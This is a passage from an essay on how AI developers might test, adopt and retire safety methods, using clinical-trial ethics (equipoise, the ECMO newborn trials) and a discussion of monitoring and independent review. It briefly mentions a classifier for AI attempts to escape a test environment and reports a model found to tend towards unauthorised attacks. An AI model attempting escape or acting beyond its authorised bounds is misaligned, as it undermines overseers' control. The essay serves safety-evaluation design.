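Retiring the old method needs its own evidence because, while both methods are running, their combined results don't show what the new one would miss alone. With filters, the developer can find out by recording which filter flags each attack. Suppose the two filters stop 1,000 attacks in a month, of which 700 trigger both, 250 only the new filter and 50 only the old one. Retiring the old filter would let through about 50 more attacks a month, and probably more later, as attackers discover what the remaining filter misses. Training methods leave no such record, so the developer has to train a model without the old method and take that model through the earlier stages.

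The developer can wait to retire the old method, because the new one is already protecting users by then. But if the developer never retires any old methods, their errors can add up. For example, if five filters each wrongly block 1% of honest requests, and they seldom block the same ones, together they block nearly 5%.

### When experts disagree

During a limited release, most users don't get a method that its inventors believe is better. Doctors who run trials have the same problem when they assign a promising treatment at random. According to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, the answer that came to dominate the debate was the one the ethicist Freedman gave in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987).

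Equipoise is genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Theoretical equipoise, as Freedman calls it, requires the evidence for each treatment to be exactly balanced, so results from the first few patients can end it. It no longer held after the small test of two filters, which showed the new one was about 82% likely to be better. Clinical equipoise requires only that the expert community disagree about which treatment to prefer, so an investigator may strongly favour one treatment if she recognises that competent colleagues favour the other.

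Freedman sets two conditions for an ethical trial:

1. At the start, experts disagree about which treatment is better.
2. The trial's design makes it reasonable to expect that the result will settle the disagreement.

The trial should stop once the evidence is so strong that no open-minded expert who knew it would still choose the other treatment.

Alignment midtraining probably meets the first condition, since researchers at leading companies have reached different conclusions about it. The second condition is harder to meet. If a developer withholds a method from users for a test too small to persuade anyone, it exposes them to risk for nothing. Freedman similarly criticizes trials run under such special circumstances that doctors can't apply the results.

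The expert community is also harder to identify in AI than in medicine. Sometimes the only people who know the details of a new method work for the company that invented it. A dozen colleagues agreeing that the method is better is not the kind of consensus Freedman had in mind, so the company should show its evidence to outside experts, in confidence if necessary.

Equipoise seems to conflict with choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. A developer that is 82% sure a new filter is better would normally install it for everybody, but equipoise permits keeping some users on the old one. Freedman replies to similar objections that good medicine depends on evidence that convinces the profession, so a doctor's hunch has no special authority. This reply works well when the developer has only a hunch, but is weaker when it has test results that merely fall short of convincing sceptics.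 The conflict mostly disappears if the developer counts the value of information, because what it learns from a few users can protect all later ones.

### Trials of a machine for newborns

Some newborns with severe lung failure would recover if they could survive the first days. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a baby's blood through an artificial lung outside the body so that the baby's own lungs can rest. The procedure is invasive, and doctors feared it would cause bleeding in the brain. By 1985, several American hospitals had reported that at least 80% of babies survived with ECMO, in groups where doctors expected 20% or fewer to survive without it. None of these reports had a control group from the same period.

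At the University of Michigan, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns (*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, 1985). They were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the babies, so they used a "play-the-winner" design, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Each baby gets the treatment on the ball drawn, and the ball goes back. If the baby survives, the researchers add another ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

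The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which made the odds 3 to 1 that the next baby would be assigned to ECMO. Every later baby got ECMO, and all 11 babies who received it survived.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Critics pointed out that the one baby in the control group had been the sickest in the study. The design made such a lopsided split likely. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment always failed, on average only about two of the first ten babies would get conventional treatment, and more than a third of such trials would have one control baby or none. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind, which would have raised the average to about three.

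Doctors at two Boston hospitals thought the question was still open. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes their trial, which O'Rourke and colleagues reported that year. The doctors assigned babies to the two treatments in equal numbers until four babies had died in either group, then gave every later baby the other treatment. The fourth death on conventional treatment came after 19 babies had been assigned.

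British doctors were still not convinced. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, say that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back wider use of ECMO. The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) therefore enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals. The babies either went to a specialist centre for possible ECMO or stayed where they were for conventional care.

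| Trial | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, randomised phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, 1989, second phase | – | 1 of 20 |
| UK, 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

Early supporters of ECMO were right that it saved lives, but they overestimated how many babies would die without it. The Boston doctors had looked up 13 similar babies from 1982 and 1983, of whom 11 had died, but only four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died in the trial. A developer that compares a limited release with last year's failure rate can make the same mistake, so it should run a control group at the same time.

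ECMO also did worse in wider use. Only one of 40 babies given ECMO in the two American trials died, compared with almost a third of those assigned to it in Britain. The British group included more babies with a hole in the diaphragm. Many of the babies in that group had to travel a long way, and 16% never received ECMO.

*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002) pooled these trials with a fourth, of 28 babies, and found a clear benefit. It also reported how the British children were doing at age four. Of the 18 babies with a hole in the diaphragm assigned to ECMO, 16 had died or were severely disabled. All 17 such babies on conventional treatment had died in hospital. It remained unclear whether ECMO gave this group a lasting benefit, and early survival figures alone would have hidden that uncertainty.

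If the babies assigned to conventional treatment in the UK trial had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more of them would have left hospital alive. Using only the results from the first 19 babies in Boston, Ware calculated that ECMO was already 89% likely to be better, and he thought further random assignment would have been hard to defend. In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the earlier evidence had made even the Boston trial unethical.

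Berry's case is strong if the only question is what was best for the next baby in Boston. But many doctors elsewhere did not accept the evidence, and their patients would have gone without ECMO with or without a trial. The UK trial met both of Freedman's conditions. The Michigan trial met the first but was unlikely to meet the second. Its design gave conventional treatment to about five fewer babies than an even split would have, but its result settled little, and the Boston and UK trials then gave conventional treatment to 102 babies. A balanced trial of 12 babies might not have convinced the sceptics either, but a somewhat larger one might have made some of the later trials unnecessary.

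### Who bears the risk in an AI trial

Before a release, the subjects of a trial are models. Withholding a safety method from half of them takes computing power and time, so the developer doesn't need equipoise and can even include a group with no safety method. The developer therefore has much less excuse than the Michigan doctors for an inconclusive trial. Delay can still harm people if the existing method is failing in a product they use.

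After a release, users and third parties bear the risk. In medicine, the main safeguard is consent, but it can be incomplete. In the Michigan and Boston ECMO trials, doctors asked for consent only after treatments had been randomly assigned, and only from parents whose babies were to get ECMO. Ware defends this as a way to spare the other parents distress but concedes that it raises difficult questions. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in technology companies' experiments on social media platforms don't give consent at all and rarely know they are taking part.

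An AI developer could ask its users for consent, but it can't ask the future victim of a fraud that one of them plans with the model's help, so the design of the trial has to protect such people. Everyone should get at least the existing method, and the developer should learn all it can offline before the trial starts. *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials* points out that equipoise can also justify testing a routine treatment whose benefit nobody has established. A developer could use this argument to withhold an unproven existing safety method from some users, but it can usually find out whether the method works by testing models in a sealed environment instead.

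Suppose a product handles a million relevant cases a week. The old filter fails in 6 of every 10,000, and the developer hopes that adding a new one will lower this to 4. The developer adds the new filter for 90% of cases, chosen at random, and leaves the other 10% with the old filter alone. If the new filter does lower the rate to 4, the trial has an 80% chance of showing it after about nine days, by which time the group left with the old filter will have had about 25 extra failures. If the new filter instead interferes with the old one and raises the rate to 8, installing it everywhere, with no control group, would cause 200 extra failures a week until somebody noticed. The trial is easy to justify if a typical failure is a rude answer. But if a single failure could help someone kill many people, the developer should not withhold a filter that probably works in order to measure it more precisely.

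Most releases are gradual, so some users have to wait. Choosing the first users at random doesn't lengthen the average wait, and it gives the developer a fair control group. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that technology companies' experiments are usually much shorter than medical trials. Nine days is enough to count failures visible in a conversation, but crimes committed with the model's help may not be discovered until months later.

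### People who dislike experiments

The public may object to such a trial more than to either filter. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked people about nine kinds of decision. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow the steps that prevent deadly infections. Some people read that he printed the steps on posters, others that he printed them on the doctors' badges, and others that he assigned patients at random to doctors with one or the other. On average, people rated the experiment less acceptable than either policy.

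Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that such averages can mislead. Suppose 10% of users dislike filter A because it blocks violent fiction, and a different 10% dislike filter B because it reads their files. An experiment with both filters will offend 20% of users, even if nobody minds experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that researchers should compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the worse policy. When they estimated this for seven of the scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 and the worse policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. Their estimate required some guesswork because each participant had rated only one option, so they had to pair answers from different people.

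They criticise the hospital scenario for a different reason. Only the experiment has a director who knows of two ways to save lives and withholds one from each patient without explanation. People may object to that rather than to the random assignment.

Meyer and colleagues answered in *Reply to Mislavsky et al* (2019) that people sometimes really are averse to experiments and that their critics had studied low-stakes experiments by companies. They then ran five preregistered studies in which the same people rated both the policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that some people object to an experiment even though they approve of both policies in it. This answers the statistical criticism, but as Dietvorst and colleagues had already pointed out, having the same people rate everything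 doesn't remove the problem with the hospital scenario.

Researchers still disagree about how general experiment aversion is. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study once, ran six variations of it, and concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact repetition reproduced the effect perfectly and that the variations changed too much to count against it.

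Even if the aversion to experiments is real, it doesn't show that experiments are wrong. A company that gives everyone an untested filter exposes more people to it than one that starts with a tenth of its users. But the aversion gives companies a motive to avoid trials, since they may get less criticism for confidently choosing the wrong method than for openly testing it. A developer can reduce objections by testing only methods it would be willing to defend individually, and by explaining publicly why it doesn't yet know which is better.

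### Adopting a method in an emergency

After a serious incident, a developer may not have time for all the stages. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to escape a test environment is the kind of measure that a developer can reasonably adopt quickly, because it adds a protection and removes none. Before switching on such a measure, a developer should at least

- recreate the incident in a simulation, with variations, and check that the measure stops it
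- run the measure on ordinary tasks to see how often it interferes
- search briefly for ways in which it could make things worse
- make sure that somebody can switch it off within minutes.

If a filter stops all 30 independent variations of a known attack, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 10% of such cases. If it raises no false alarms in 300 ordinary tasks, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%. These results are enough to justify adding the filter temporarily when there is no other defence against the attack, but they would be poor evidence for replacing an existing technique.

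An emergency is a bad time to retire an old method or change how a model is trained, because the developer can't quickly undo either. If the existing protections are plainly inadequate, it is usually better to pause the dangerous activity, as OpenAI did with its largest planned training run, than to rush in a replacement.

Temporary measures tend to become permanent. Demand for ECMO grew rapidly at the Boston hospitals as soon as staff heard the results, although Ware thought important questions remained open. To prevent this, a developer can give an emergency measure an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, and specify which test it must pass by then, on how many cases, and who is responsible. Approval lapses unless someone presents the result, so the usual tendency to do nothing would end the unproven measure rather than extend it.

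However, letting a safeguard lapse must not expose users to the original danger again. This would happen if a filter switched itself off after 90 days because the team had failed to test it. The developer should decide in advance on a safe state to return to, such as suspending the activity that caused the incident. It could also allow one extension, approved by someone outside the team.

A period without incidents is not enough to confirm that the measure works. If such incidents used to happen about four times a year, there is a 37% chance of none in the next three months even if the measure does nothing. Developers also tend to introduce these measures after an unusually bad period, when incidents would probably have become less frequent anyway. They should therefore confirm the measure by running new staged attacks with and without it.

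### Who should judge the results

The company that wants to release a model has an interest in each of these decisions. In the UK trial of ECMO, an independent committee watched the results as they came in and, once the benefit was clear, advised the trial's leaders to stop. The Boston trial had no such committee because its organisers thought the trial was too small to need one. Ware later wrote that an outside group might have helped with the difficult ethical and scientific decisions.

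These committees keep investigators from seeing early results, but Freedman argues that a doctor can't ethically agree to remain ignorant, because she has a duty to find out what would help her patient. Engineers have no patients, but they have a duty to act on signs of danger. The committee can relieve them of that duty only if it sees failures promptly and has the power to stop the trial.

AI developers have some of the parts of such a system. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning require a dissent report, but an OpenAI employee writes it and OpenAI executives judge it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from outside, and it found a tendency towards unauthorised attacks in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test of whether the model stays within bounds had not revealed. That is a good argument for outside testing, but finding a fault in a finished model is a different job from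 deciding whether one safety method should replace another.

A sensible division of labour would have the inventors supply the method and everything they know about it, another team run the trial, and a few outsiders check the results against conditions fixed beforehand. The company would still decide whether to adopt the method, but if it continued after a condition for going back had been met, it would have to publish the outsiders' objection and its own reasons. For a small offline trial, a colleague from another team is enough to check the results. Outsiders are most useful before a limited release, when mistakes begin to affect the public, and before the old method is retired, when mistakes become harder to reverse.

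Outside auditors can be biased too. One who depends on the company for future work may be too lenient, and one known for criticising it may be too harsh. Fixed terms and payment that doesn't depend on the verdict reduce the first problem, and written conditions reduce both. Complete independence is rare even in medicine. Elbourne and colleagues, who reviewed the ECMO trials, had also helped to run the British trial, and its data largely determined the review's overall result. They declared this, and two of them separately assessed each trial's methods without considering its results. Readers can check their reasoning because the deaths in every trial are public, but companies seldom publish the failures in their trials of safety methods.
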